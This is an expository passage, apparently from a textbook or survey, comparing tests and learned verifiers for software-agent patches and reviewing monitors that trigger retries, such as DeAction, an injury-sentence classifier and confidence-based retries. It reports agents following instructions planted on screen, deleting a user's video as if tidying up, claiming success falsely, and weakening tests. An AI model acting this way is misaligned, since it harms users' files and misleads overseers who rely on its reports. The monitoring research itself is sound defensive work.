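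## Benchmarks that compare tests and learned verifiers on software agents

Tests and learned verifiers can both check an agent's software repairs, so researchers can compare the two on the same candidates. Most of these comparisons use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from Python projects on GitHub. The agent receives the description of an issue and a copy of the repository from before the fix, and submits a patch. The benchmark grades the patch with tests that the agent has not seen. Some of these tests fail on the original code and should pass after the repair, while others already pass and should continue to do so.

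The agent's own checker cannot use these hidden tests, because they come with the developers' fix. Instead, it can run the tests already in the repository, write new ones, or judge the patch without running it.

### One checker of each kind

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) built a learned verifier and a test-based checker, and applied both to the same patches. The agent was an open model with 32 billion parameters that they had trained on successful runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It attempted each issue 26 times.

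The test-based checker has two parts. A filter runs the repository's existing tests and keeps only the patches that do best on them, which removes patches that break working code. A separate testing agent then writes about ten new tests for the issue. It can read the existing tests and run its own before it finishes. Each remaining patch scores one point for every new test it passes.

The learned verifier is a 14-billion-parameter model that reads the issue, the agent's trajectory and the final patch. The researchers trained it on 5,700 runs, half of them successful, to answer "yes" if the patch is correct and "no" if it is not. Its score is

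P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each answer. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the score is 0.75.

The table shows the share of issues solved with each way of choosing among the 26 patches. The last column gives the improvement over a single run as a share of the 30 points that perfect selection would have added:

| Choice of patch | Issues solved | Share of available gain |
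|---|---|---|
| Single run | 34.4% | 0% |
| Learned verifier | 42.8% | 28% |
| Tests | 43.7% | 31% |
| Tests and learned verifier | 51.0% | 55% |
| Perfect selection (coverage) | 64.4% | 100% |

The shares are approximate. Jain and colleagues drew 25 of the 26 runs with more randomness than usual, so the chance that a patch picked at random from the 26 is correct may differ from 34.4 percent.

Each checker alone stopped improving after relatively few agent runs, at nearly the same level. Combining them almost doubled the gain without any more runs. The combined checker still returned a wrong patch for 49 percent of the issues. For 36 percent of all issues, none of the 26 patches was correct, and for the other 13 percent, at least one was correct but the checker did not choose it.

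The 51 percent result was a record for agents built on open models in April 2025, but it has long been out of date. Even then, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 62.3 percent with a single run, so a team with a weak agent may gain more from a better model than from 25 extra runs.

### How the combined score works

The combined rule first keeps only the patches with the highest verifier scores, then filters them with the existing tests. For each remaining patch, it adds the verifier score to the number of new tests the patch passes. The verifier score is between 0 and 1, so at this stage it only breaks ties between patches that pass the same number of new tests.

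In the shop's discount bug, patches 2 and 3 each passed all ten tests, and the learned verifier gave them 0.91 and 0.84. Their combined scores are 10.91 and 10.84, so the rule selects patch 2, which is wrong. If the testing agent adds an eleventh test with a fixed-amount code, patch 2 fails it and stays at 10.91, while patch 3 passes and rises to 11.84. A single test can therefore overrule the verifier, even if the test is bad. The initial cut by verifier score limits the damage, because a bad test can only promote a patch that the verifier already rates fairly highly. Without this cut, the share of issues solved fell from 51.0 to 49.8 percent.

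Much of the improvement came from tests that already existed. The verifier alone reached 42.9 percent. Adding the existing tests raised the result to 47.4 percent, and adding new ones raised it to 51.0 percent. A project with few tests of its own would lose much of the gain from existing tests. When the new tests came from Agentless, an earlier system that writes tests without interacting with the repository, the result was 48.8 percent instead of 51.0.

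Writing more tests also improved results more than producing more patches. When Jain and colleagues increased the number of patches per issue from 16 to 21, the share of issues solved rose from 47.6 to 48.4 percent. When they instead ran the testing agent five more times, it rose to 49.3 percent, and these runs usually take much less compute than generating patches.

### Tests that tie or mislead

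To find out why tests alone did not do better, Jain and colleagues divided the patches for each issue into correct and wrong ones. A new test could separate the best correct patches from the best wrong ones if at least one patch in one group passed it and none in the other did. For most issues, fewer than 20 percent of the tests could do this, or at most one test in a set of ten.

Under this strict standard, a test that 20 of 21 wrong patches fail does not count as separating the groups if the last wrong patch and a correct one both pass it. The figure therefore understates how many wrong patches the tests eliminate. But a wrong patch that passes can still tie with a correct one, and the more patches there are, the more likely it is that at least one wrong patch will pass a given test.

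Many of the new tests were of little use. Some passed on the unrepaired code, so they did not reproduce the bug. Others failed on the developers' own fix, mostly because the tests contained errors.

The most harmful tests pass at least one wrong patch and fail every correct one. Jain and colleagues call them "toxic", a term from work on *CodeT*. The test in the earlier example that expected square(3) to be 6 was toxic. Toxic tests were rare overall, but for a small group of issues they made up as much as 10 percent of the tests. If a correct patch and a wrong one tie on nine tests, a toxic tenth test can change the result. Such ties are likely to be common, since so few tests distinguish between the patches.

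### A verifier that trusts the agent's account

The learned verifier had a different weakness. It relied partly on the agent's trajectory, although only the final patch determines whether the issue is solved. When Jain and colleagues trained a version that saw only the patch, the share of issues solved with 26 runs fell from 42.8 to 37.6 percent, and accuracy in judging individual runs fell from 71.8 to 68.0 percent.

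The researchers then looked at which parts of the trajectory the verifier weighted most when it output "yes". In a failed run on SymPy, a mathematics library, the two passages with the most weight were the agent's claims of success. In one, the agent listed reproducing the issue and covering the edge cases as done. The other began "Great! The fix works." An agent that has misunderstood an issue can easily write such sentences, because its patch does what it thinks the issue requires.

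The verifier still selected better patches when it could read the agent's trajectory, which also contains real evidence, such as the output of programs the agent ran. The attention weights that the researchers examined are only a rough guide to what caused the verifier's answer. But the example does show a kind of error that a test would not make, since a test result does not depend on how confident the agent sounds. Because tests and verifiers make different mistakes, each can correct some of the other's.

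### Selecting a patch and judging a patch

Best-of-n results are weak evidence of whether a verifier's scores mean the same thing on different tasks. In *SWE-RM*, for example, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found that two of their early verifiers improved an agent's results by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, when selecting among its runs. But when the researchers used the verifiers' scores as rewards for training an agent, training went smoothly with one verifier and collapsed with the other.

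Two other measures showed the difference. Shum and colleagues calculated the area under the ROC curve (AUC) over all runs on all issues together, and the two verifiers differed by 0.095. They also differed in calibration. When a verifier is well calibrated, 90 percent of the patches it scores at 0.9 are correct, and likewise for other scores. The better verifier's calibration error was about a third of the other's.

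A small invented example shows how these properties can diverge. Suppose the agent writes one correct and one wrong patch for each of two bugs, and a verifier gives them these scores:

| Bug | Correct patch | Wrong patch |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Best-of-2 picks the correct patch for both bugs. But the correct patch for B scores lower than the wrong patch for A, so correct patches outscore wrong ones in only three of the four possible pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.75. If the shop instead accepted any patch that scored at least 0.5, it would accept the wrong patch for A and reject the correct one for B. Halving all four scores would change the calibration but not the ranking or the AUC.

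Best-of-n needs only a good ranking of the patches for each bug, while threshold resampling with one threshold for all bugs needs scores that are comparable between bugs. A team that wants to send doubtful patches to a person also needs well-calibrated scores, so that a score of 0.7 means about a 70% chance that the patch is correct. To measure calibration, Shum and colleagues sorted runs into ten bands by score. In each band, they took the difference between the average score and the share of runs that were correct, then averaged these differences across bands, giving more weight to bands with more runs.

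The three measures sometimes favored different verifiers. In one comparison, the researchers varied the ratio of successful to failed runs in the training data. For their strongest agent, the verifier trained at a 1:4 ratio made the best selections. The runs it chose solved 71.8 percent of the issues, but its average calibration error was 0.30. With a verifier trained at 2:1, the chosen runs solved 71.0 percent, and the error was 0.12. The 0.8-point difference is only four of 500 issues, so the second verifier seems the better choice for a team using the scores for anything besides ranking.

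### A larger verifier and stronger agents

The final version of SWE-RM learned from about 100,000 runs. Shum and colleagues compared it with checkers from three earlier systems, using 32 runs per issue. These were Agentless, a learned verifier called SWE-Gym, and DeepSWE, which has improved versions of both R2E-Gym checkers. Two of the agents used the models Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max:

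| Choice of patch | Type of checker | Flash | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | None | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless | Tests | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE | Tests | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| SWE-Gym | Learned verifier | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE | Learned verifier | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | Learned verifier | 62.0% | 74.6% |

With the stronger model, three of the four older checkers gave worse results than a single run, so a checker has to improve as agents do if it is to add anything. The losses are small, at most ten issues, but the team would have paid for 31 extra runs to get them. A single run by this model also solved more issues than perfect selection among R2E-Gym's 26 runs would have.

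SWE-RM had some advantages over the other learned verifiers. Its training data included runs by both Qwen models, and it could read up to 256,000 tokens at once, whereas the older verifiers had limits of 32,000 to 76,000. In a separate test, Shum and colleagues varied this limit. Raising it from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens increased the share of runs the verifier could score from 12.5 to 100 percent, and the share of issues solved by selection from 67.4 to 74.4 percent. Some of SWE-RM's lead may therefore come from reading the whole run. However, it also did best on runs by OpenHands-LM-32B, a model from another developer, with 48.8 percent compared with 44.6 for the next best checker.

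The comparison does not include selecting patches with SWE-RM and tests together, so it does not show that tests are unnecessary. Combining them did help in training, where an agent given feedback from both solved 54.8 percent of the issues in one run, compared with 51.8 percent for an agent given feedback from tests alone.

Whether more runs per issue helped also depended on the amount of training data. Verifiers trained on more than 20,000 runs generally selected better as the number of runs per issue grew to 32, but with fewer than 5,000 training runs, the share of issues solved could fall. Shum and colleagues attribute the decline to verifiers mistakenly giving high scores to unfamiliar runs. Overoptimization can therefore begin at far fewer attempts for software agents than the 400 at which Cobbe and colleagues saw it on school mathematics problems.

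### Checklists written after inspecting the repository

A learned verifier gives a score without saying what is wrong with the patch. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, tried a more explicit method. Before looking at any patch, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository and writes a checklist for the issue. The items cover four areas: whether the changes are small and in the right place, whether they do what the issue asks, whether they avoid cheating such as weakening tests, and whether the code should run as intended. Each item has a weight w from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then reads a patch and gives each item a mark s, which is 1 if the patch satisfies it and 0 if not. The patch's score is

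Σws / Σw,

the weighted share of items that it satisfies. Nobody has to run the patch.

The checklist agent could read the existing code and tests, but not the hidden tests, the developers' fix or the project's later history. Because of the weakness Jain and colleagues had found, GPT-5 did not see the trajectory of the agent that wrote the patch.

The researchers compared this method with four others on 16 runs per issue. One picks the patch that is most similar to the other 15. In another, GPT-5 judges each patch directly. In the remaining two, Sonnet 4.5 writes either new tests or its own patch, and the system picks the candidate that passes the most tests or resembles Sonnet's patch most closely. The table shows the share of issues solved, with the share of the available gain in brackets:

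| Choice of patch | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.6% (0%) | 39.6% (0%) |
| Most similar to the others | 33.2% (37%) | 47.6% (31%) |
| New tests | 33.6% (38%) | 49.0% (36%) |
| Most similar to Sonnet's patch | 35.0% (43%) | 49.6% (38%) |
| Direct judgment by GPT-5 | 37.1% (50%) | 50.2% (41%) |
| Checklist | 40.6% (63%) | 54.2% (56%) |
| Perfect selection | 51.4% (100%) | 65.6% (100%) |

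The checklist alone captured about as much of the available gain as tests and a verifier together did in R2E-Gym. But its checkers were much newer and larger models, so this does not show that checklists are as good as the combination. The test-based method here was also weaker in one respect, because it used only new tests and lacked R2E-Gym's filter of existing tests. Raghavendra and colleagues found that a simple combination of checklist and tests could work better than either alone.

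Exploring the repository made the checklists more precise. For a bug in the formatting of keyboard shortcuts, a checklist based only on the issue required a change to "the kbd role implementation file", while the one written after exploration named the class and the file. Without access to the repository, the method's solve rate was 4.0 points lower with Qwen3-32B's patches and 1.4 points lower with Qwen3-Coder's.

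The quality of the checklist mattered more than the quality of the model that applied it. Selection among Qwen3-Coder's patches solved about 43 percent of the issues when Qwen3-32B wrote the checklists, and about 54 percent when the best models wrote them. Replacing GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5-mini as judge reduced the result only from 54.2 to 52.6 percent. A team can therefore write one good checklist per issue and apply it cheaply to many patches. On average, writing a checklist and scoring 16 patches cost $0.29 per issue, compared with $0.52 for writing and running new tests.

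A team that pays for a stronger model to inspect the repository could also have it write the patch, but the comparison doesn't include that option. The method makes more sense if a cheaper model can write the checklists. Raghavendra and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 2,000 of Sonnet's checklist-writing runs, and it then selected patches better than a version of the same model trained to judge them directly.

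Checklists can also be too specific. The developers' own fixes, which all pass the hidden tests, earned an average of only 82 percent of the weighted points on Sonnet's checklists. They lost points mainly on items about where and how much to change the code. One checklist required a patch to set a particular variable before a particular function call, although another solution might have worked. Such requirements do no harm in best-of-n if all the patches lose the same points, but they can make the checker score a wrong patch in the expected place above a correct one elsewhere.

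### Selecting from the agent's internal states

Checking a set of long runs can take more tokens than producing them. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured this for DeepSWE-Preview, an open agent that combines tests and a learned verifier in four stages. The verifier first scores all runs and keeps half. Existing tests and then new tests narrow the set further, and the verifier's scores decide among the runs that remain. With 16 runs per issue, producing the runs took about 850,000 tokens and checking them took about 1,050,000. Most of the checking tokens were used by the verifier, which read every run from the beginning.

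LatentSift replaces the first stage with information that the agent's model has already computed. As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Han and colleagues stored the hidden states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed runs on repositories outside the benchmark. For each step of a new run, the filter finds the nearest state from a failed run and the nearest from a successful one, and calculates

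margin = distance to the failed state − distance to the successful state.

A positive margin means the step looks more like a step from a successful run. The filter averages the margins over the run, with more weight on later steps. It does this separately for the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the output it received, and ranks the 16 runs on each. A run's score is the lowest of its three ranks, so it must rank well on all three to score well. A small model trained on the same stored runs also ranks the 16 runs, and the filter averages the two results to choose which half to keep. The later stages stay the same, except that the verifier reads only the runs that remain after the tests.

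| Agent | Original four stages | With LatentSift | Checking tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview | 59.3% | 60.1% | 62% |
| CWM | 54.2% | 54.2% | 50% |
| R2E-Gym, 32 billion parameters | 46.6% | 47.7% | 49% |
| R2E-Gym, 14 billion parameters | 43.3% | 43.0% | 49% |

Accuracy rises or falls by a few issues, so the main benefit is lower token use. For the larger R2E-Gym agent, DeepSWE's verifier reached 49.7 percent, higher than either option in the table, but used about twice as many tokens as LatentSift.

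Jain and colleagues had reported 49.4 percent for this larger agent with 16 runs and their own verifier, higher than the 46.6 percent in the table. Han and colleagues generated only one set of tests per issue, which may explain part of the difference.

Much simpler filters also did fairly well. With only the shortest half of the runs, by number of steps, the larger R2E-Gym agent solved 47.6 percent of the issues, almost the same as with LatentSift. DeepSWE-Preview solved 58.4 percent, 1.7 points less than with LatentSift. Even a random half contained a correct patch for 93 percent of the issues that the agent had solved at least once, compared with 98 percent for LatentSift. Most of the saving comes from having the verifier read about four runs instead of 16, so a filter based on length would probably save a similar amount. It makes sense to try a length filter first, especially since LatentSift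 needs hidden states, which companies that sell closed models do not normally provide.

An agent can also save computation by choosing between actions during a run, rather than finishing several runs and discarding all but one. In *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the agent proposes several possible actions at each step, and a model scores them against a checklist for the issue. In the version that uses the least computation, the agent carries out only the highest-scoring action. But if the model misjudges an early action, there is no other finished run to select with tests later.

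### Errors in the hidden tests

All of these comparisons use hidden tests to decide whether a patch is correct, but those tests can accept wrong patches. Raghavendra and colleagues describe an issue in Matplotlib, a charting library, which crashed when a user saved a figure containing a small inset chart and asked for tight margins. The agent's patch prevented the crash by giving the inset a size of zero whenever some information was missing. It passed the hidden tests, but Matplotlib then ignored the inset when laying out the saved figure. The patch scored low on the checklist, which required the inset to keep its size and position.

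To see how common this was, the researchers took a sample of 100 issues and examined patches that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7 on the checklist. GPT-5 classified 54 percent of the failed checklist items as useful, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an edge case. It classified the other 46 percent as unhelpful, for example because they required one particular solution. A human review would be more convincing, since GPT-5 had also applied the checklists. But if even some of the objections it classified as useful are right, the benchmark sometimes penalizes a checker for rejecting a bad patch.

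Hidden tests can also reject correct patches, in which case a checker gets no credit for picking them. Shum and colleagues note that tests from real repositories are often too specific, or even unrelated to the issue, and later reviews found such faults in SWE-bench.

The same kinds of errors affect the training of learned verifiers, because tests also label their training runs. Shum and colleagues removed tasks that no run had solved, since many had unfair tests or vague descriptions. They expect a large and varied set of runs to average out the remaining errors. That can work for random errors, but not for defects that tests regularly miss. For example, if developers rarely test how a patch affects speed, a verifier trained on labels from their tests may not learn to penalize slow code, and hidden tests with the same gap would not reveal the problem. A checklist that penalized slow code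 could rank lower on the benchmark even if its choices were better for users.

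## Trials of monitors that trigger a retry

A shop can test a patch by running it on a copy of its program and then discarding the copy. It can't test emailing a customer, paying for a purchase or deleting the only copy of a file this way. A recovery block restores the program's earlier state after a failed test, but that doesn't undo these actions. The shop has to check them beforehand, by predicting what they will do.

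Unlike a test, a monitor that checks an action before it runs has to predict the action's effect, and the prediction can be wrong. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wanted help aligning text with tab stops in a word processor. The agent selected all the text and clicked a button in the toolbar. The monitor allowed the click because it expected the formatting to change. The click opened the print dialog instead, which would have been obvious from the next screen.

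When a monitor flags an action, the system can draw a fresh sample, so the agent tries again from the same situation without being told that anything was wrong. It can also ask for a revision and give the agent a written explanation of the problem, or defer the decision to a stronger model or a person.

Suppose the shop's agent proposes to send its apology to the whole mailing list. A fresh sample will almost certainly fix this if it was a slip that the agent makes once in fifty attempts. If the agent has misread the task and would choose the mailing list every time, a fresh sample won't help, though a revision or a deferral might.

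### Redrawing sentences that describe an injury

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports an early trial of drawing fresh samples, using stories instead of agents. A language model continued a piece of fan fiction by one sentence, in which no one was allowed to be injured. A smaller model, the classifier, estimated the chance that the sentence introduced an injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. If the estimate was above a set threshold, the system discarded the sentence and drew another, up to 100 times. If all 100 failed, it returned nothing.

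To avoid making the stories noticeably worse, the researchers had contractors compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones. They then chose the strictest threshold at which they could be confident that the filtered sentences would win at least 48 percent of comparisons. At that threshold, the system discarded any sentence to which the classifier gave more than about a 0.2 percent chance of describing an injury. In a separate check on 5,000 story openings, the filtered sentences won 49.2 to 49.6 percent of comparisons, depending on the version of the classifier, close to the 50 percent expected if filtering had no effect on quality.

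At that threshold, the classifier missed 2 or 3 of the 2,447 injuries in a test set of about 100,000 sentences. It also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences, which were far more common, so roughly nine out of ten rejected sentences had nothing wrong with them. Each false alarm only triggered another draw, and the next harmless sentence was usually just as good, so false alarms mattered much less than they would if a person had to review each one.

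Ziegler and colleagues estimated that 2 to 5 in 100,000 of the sentences returned by the filtered system would describe an injury, compared with about 2,400 in 100,000 without the filter. When counting misses in the test set, they gave more weight to openings for which the classifier rejected many continuations, such as one in the middle of a sword fight. The system draws more sentences after these openings, and each one is another chance for a miss. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on two or three sentences, and the researchers warn that the true rate could be substantially higher.

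They also tried to make the classifier harder to fool through adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that a model gets wrong and training it on them. Contractors wrote violent passages that the classifier scored as safe, GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, and contractors then rewrote other passages with a tool that suggested word changes likely to lower the score. Training on all of this roughly doubled the average time a contractor needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

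The remaining failures also seemed milder. In a small sample of each classifier's failures, the worst for the original classifier was a conversation revealing that a character had lost a hand, and the worst for the final classifier was a scene in the afterlife implying that a character's father had died. But the researchers could still construct blunter failures themselves using the tool.

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary sentences, where the original and final classifiers each missed two injuries. With so few misses, even 100,000 labeled sentences could not have revealed a modest improvement. For accidental errors, the gain in this trial came from the strict threshold and the ease of redrawing rejected text.

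Such a strict threshold would probably not work well for an agent. A story can continue harmlessly in many ways, but an agent that has finished its work may have only one sensible next step. If the monitor rejects that step, resampling can only repeat it or replace it with something worse. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of their system's reliability to the strict threshold and leave open whether other tasks would allow one.

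### How DeAction checks a computer-use agent

Computer-use agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots and issuing mouse clicks and keystrokes. Ning and colleagues built DeAction, a monitor that examines every action such an agent proposes before the action runs. DeAction works with any computer-use agent because it does not need access to the agent's reasoning.

The monitor looks for misaligned actions, which the researchers define as actions that follow instructions from somebody other than the user, have harmful or unauthorized consequences, or cannot reasonably be seen as part of the task. A slow, exploratory or unsuccessful action still counts as good if it is a genuine attempt to do what the user asked.

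Checking works in two stages. In the fast check, a language model decides whether the action is an obvious step toward the user's goal, such as opening the mail program when the task is to send an email. The model is limited to one sentence of explanation. If the step is obvious, the action runs. Otherwise a longer analysis follows, in which a model looks for planted instructions on the screen, works out what the click or keystroke does, predicts the result and compares it with the user's request.

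The monitor also needs a record of the earlier steps. Screenshots of all of them would be slow to process, so another model describes each completed step in a sentence or two. These descriptions averaged 41 tokens, compared with more than 1,000 for a screenshot. Using them instead of screenshots also improved the monitor's judgments and cut the time per check from 18 to 11 seconds.

If the longer analysis finds a problem, the agent receives that analysis with its rejected action and has to propose a different action. DeAction checks the new proposal in the same way and allows up to three revisions. The trial tested only revision guided by feedback, not resampling without the analysis, so it cannot show how much of any benefit came from the explanation and how much from having another try.

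The explanation can also do harm when the monitor raises a false alarm. The agent's instructions state that its earlier attempts were incorrect and tell it to learn from them, so the agent reads a detailed argument against an action that was right. A fresh sample avoids this risk because the agent doesn't see the explanation.

### Results on labeled steps

Ning and colleagues assembled MisActBench, a set of 2,264 steps from 558 agent runs, to measure the monitor's accuracy. Three people labeled each step and settled disagreements by majority vote. Unlike the monitor, they could see the screenshot taken after the action as well as the one before it. Of the 2,264 steps, 1,000 were misaligned.

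The best version of DeAction, which used GPT-5.1 Thinking, caught 76.8 percent of the misaligned steps (recall), and 89.9 percent of the steps it flagged were misaligned (precision). With the same model, two earlier monitors, Task Shield and InferAct, had precisions of 61 and 56 percent, not much better than the 44 percent that flagging every step would give.

In more than half of the misaligned steps, the agent followed instructions that an attacker had planted on the screen. The other 438 were accidental. The agent did something harmful in 210 of them and something irrelevant in 228, such as opening an unrelated program.

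Harmful accidents are rare, so the researchers created most of them. A language model read a successful run and picked one of 13 kinds of mistake, such as deleting a file or changing a system setting, and a point in the run where an agent might plausibly make it. An agent then carried out the harmful action as a separate task, and the researchers inserted the resulting steps into the original run and replayed it. In one case, the user wanted a video's subtitles saved as a separate file. The agent extracted them, checked the new file and then deleted the video, as if tidying up.

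DeAction was worse at catching accidents than attacks. It caught 90 percent of the steps that followed planted instructions, 74 percent of the harmful accidents and 68 percent of the irrelevant actions. The gap between attacks and accidents is large, although these figures probably come from a different run or model, since they imply an overall recall of about 81 percent instead of 76.8. A planted instruction is visible on the screen, but nothing there shows that deleting the video is a mistake.

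The researchers checked whether the manufactured accidents were unrealistically easy to spot. The monitor caught 72.5 percent of the accidents in the manufactured runs and 66.5 percent of those in the other runs, so the lower figure is a better estimate of recall for accidents that agents commit on their own. It is still weak evidence of how well the monitor catches serious harm, because agents made only 158 such accidents unprompted and only about a sixth of these were harmful.

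Some errors came from misreading the screen. In one case, an agent clicked on the "Slide" menu of a presentation program, and the monitor raised a false alarm because it mistook the click's coordinates for those of the "Window" menu. In a different case, the monitor understood the click correctly but wrongly considered it counterproductive. The task required a command line, and the agent had closed a file window it no longer needed.

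### Why most alarms are false when mistakes are rare

The precision of 89.9 percent applies only to a set of steps in which 44 percent are bad. A working agent takes far fewer bad steps, so a larger share of the flagged steps would be false alarms, just as accepted patches were less often correct on the shop's harder bug.

The monitor's false alarm rate follows from the published figures. It caught 768 of the 1,000 bad steps. If these were 89.9 percent of all flagged steps, it flagged about 854 in total, of which 86 were good. There were 1,264 good steps, so the false alarm rate was about 7 percent. For any share of bad steps b, recall R and false alarm rate A,

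precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)A).

The table applies this to 1,000 steps with a recall of 76.8 percent and a false alarm rate of 6.8 percent:

| Share of steps that are bad | Bad steps flagged | Good steps flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 339 | 38 | 90% |
| 10% | 77 | 61 | 56% |
| 2% | 15 | 67 | 19% |
| 0.5% | 4 | 68 | 5% |

If 2 percent of steps are bad, fewer than one in five flags are correct, and getting that up to half would require a false alarm rate of about 1.6 percent at the same recall.

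Low precision does much less harm if a flag only triggers a fresh sample than if it goes to a person. A person who reviewed every flag would answer 82 questions per 1,000 steps, 67 of them needless, which could lead to approval fatigue. Suppose instead that each flag triggers a new draw, which is right 98 percent of the time, like the first one, and runs without another check. The 20 bad steps in every 1,000 then fall to about six, of which five are misses and between one and two are new mistakes. Retrying thus removes more than two thirds of the errors with 8 percent more draws, although most of those draws replace good steps.

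This calculation is optimistic, because flagged steps are probably harder than average and a new draw may repeat the old mistake. It also doesn't cover DeAction's own response, which is a written objection that may lead the agent away from a good step.

### What happened in live runs

Ning and colleagues also had DeAction supervise three agents as they worked. For these runs they used a cheaper model, GPT-5.1 Instant, which catches more bad steps but raises many more false alarms. On the labeled steps, its recall was 86.4 percent and its precision was 73.4 percent, which implies a false alarm rate of about 25 percent.

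Across all live runs, the monitor flagged 16 percent of steps. On tasks that contained planted instructions, it reduced the attack success rate by over 90 percent. But it flagged 17.8 percent of steps on those tasks, only slightly more than the 15.9 percent it flagged on OSWorld, a set of ordinary computer tasks without planted instructions.

Since the monitor flagged fewer than 16 percent of ordinary steps, its false alarm rate on them must have been well below 25 percent. One likely reason for the lower rate is that the labeled set was harder than ordinary work, because it left out waiting, clicks on empty areas and other uninformative steps. Most flags could still have been false. Nobody labeled the ordinary steps, but if 2 percent of them were bad and the monitor caught 86 percent of those, only about one flag in nine was correct.

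The researchers report that 78 percent of the flagged actions were corrected, 62 percent after one revision and 16 percent after two. An action counted as corrected when DeAction, the monitor that had flagged it, approved the agent's new proposal. No person or separate model checked the corrections. The figure therefore measures how often the agent got DeAction's approval, including any cases where DeAction wrongly flagged a good action and then approved a different one.

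Task success is a better measure, because OSWorld checks the final state of the computer. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. In the last column, the monitor used a smaller model for the fast check and the step descriptions:

| Agent | No monitor | DeAction | DeAction with smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9 | 40.7 | 40.3 |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 26.0 | 30.7 | 27.1 |
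| OpenCUA-72B | 39.0 | 39.6 | 40.6 |

With the standard version, one agent did worse, one did better and one hardly changed. The largest improvement, 4.7 points for OpenAI's agent, fell to 1.1 points with another monitor that was about equally accurate on labeled steps, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The researchers took the scores without a monitor from OSWorld's public leaderboard and did not repeat those runs, so small differences in setup could have shifted the comparison in either direction.

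The monitor seems to have had little effect on ordinary work. That is acceptable if it protects against harmful accidents, but the trial does not show how many it prevented, because OSWorld only records whether the task was completed. For example, an agent that saved the subtitles and then deleted the video might well get full marks.

Less precise monitors seemed to do more damage. Task Shield and InferAct, with the same limit of three revisions, reduced OpenCUA-72B's success rate from 39.0 to about 36.5 percent. Ning and colleagues attribute the drop to the monitors' many false alarms, which triggered needless corrections. Determining whether an interruption itself helps or harms a run would require running the same task repeatedly with and without it.

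An average step with DeAction took 28.1 seconds, including 7.2 seconds for its checks. The fast check alone approved 45 percent of actions, in about 3 seconds each. Using smaller models for everything except the longer analysis cut the estimated cost per step from 1.1 to 0.4 cents with no loss of accuracy on labeled steps. When the researchers used a smaller model for the longer analysis instead, recall fell from 75 to 66 percent and precision from 85 to 77 percent. A team on a tight budget can therefore save money by using smaller models for the routine parts and keeping a strong model for the final decision.

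### Starting again when the agent is unsure

An agent's stated confidence can trigger a retry, so no separate monitor is needed. In Ou, Li and colleagues' *BrowseConf* (2025), an agent searches the web for the answer to a difficult question and rates its confidence in the answer from 0 to 100. If the rating is below a set threshold, the agent tries again, up to ten attempts in all. If no attempt reaches the threshold, the system returns the answer with the highest confidence. This trigger can wait until an attempt is over because searching the web changes nothing outside the agent, but it would come too late to stop an action such as sending an email.

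The stated confidence was far too high. When DeepSeek-V3.1 stated 90 to 94 percent confidence, it was right 53 percent of the time. Still, higher confidence went with higher accuracy. Answers below 70 percent confidence were almost always wrong, and those above 95 percent were right more than twice as often as average. A retry rule needs only this relationship, as long as its threshold is chosen using real results.

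Ou and colleagues used a separate set of practice questions to choose the lowest bar at which the accepted answers were more accurate than all answers by a required proportion. For example, if 30 percent of all practice answers are right and the required improvement is 20 percent, at least 36 percent of the accepted answers must be right. Raising the required improvement from 5 to 10 percent improved the final results much more than raising it from 10 to 20 percent, and each increase led to more attempts.

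The trial also compared different kinds of second attempt. In one version, the agent started again from scratch, which is a fresh sample. In another, it received its own summary of the previous attempt, including contradictions and unfinished lines of reasoning. In the last, it saw its earlier answers and had to give a different one. The two informed versions resemble revision, except that the agent got no outside criticism. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the English and Chinese question sets, with the average number of attempts in brackets:

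| Model and questions | One attempt | Fresh start | With summary | Earlier answers excluded | Vote among ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, English | 33.8 | 52.1 (3.8) | 48.7 (3.3) | 54.5 (3.9) | 52.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Chinese | 38.0 | 51.6 (2.3) | 49.2 (2.1) | 54.0 (2.4) | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, English | 29.5 | 41.3 (5.7) | 40.1 (5.6) | 41.8 (5.7) | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Chinese | 51.1 | 59.2 (3.4) | 53.4 (3.7) | 54.3 (3.7) | 59.9 |

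The vote in the last column gave more weight to confident answers. Fresh starts beat it or came within two points of it, using between a quarter and just over half as many attempts as the vote.

Passing on a summary of the earlier attempt gave worse results than starting afresh in all four cases. Attempts that began with a summary were shorter, which saves computation, but an agent that reads about a failed search may continue along the same wrong path. Excluding earlier answers worked better than starting afresh in three cases and clearly worse in the fourth. In that case, the model was right on more than half of its first attempts, so more of the excluded answers were probably correct. Information from a failed attempt therefore does not reliably improve on a fresh sample, at least when it comes from the agent that failed.

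All versions stayed far below coverage, the share of questions for which at least one attempt finds the right answer. With ten attempts, coverage on the English questions was 70.3 percent for gpt-oss-120b and 68.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1. Part of the gap comes from wrong answers that the agent gave with high confidence, which end the search at once.

### Passing uncertain steps to a stronger model

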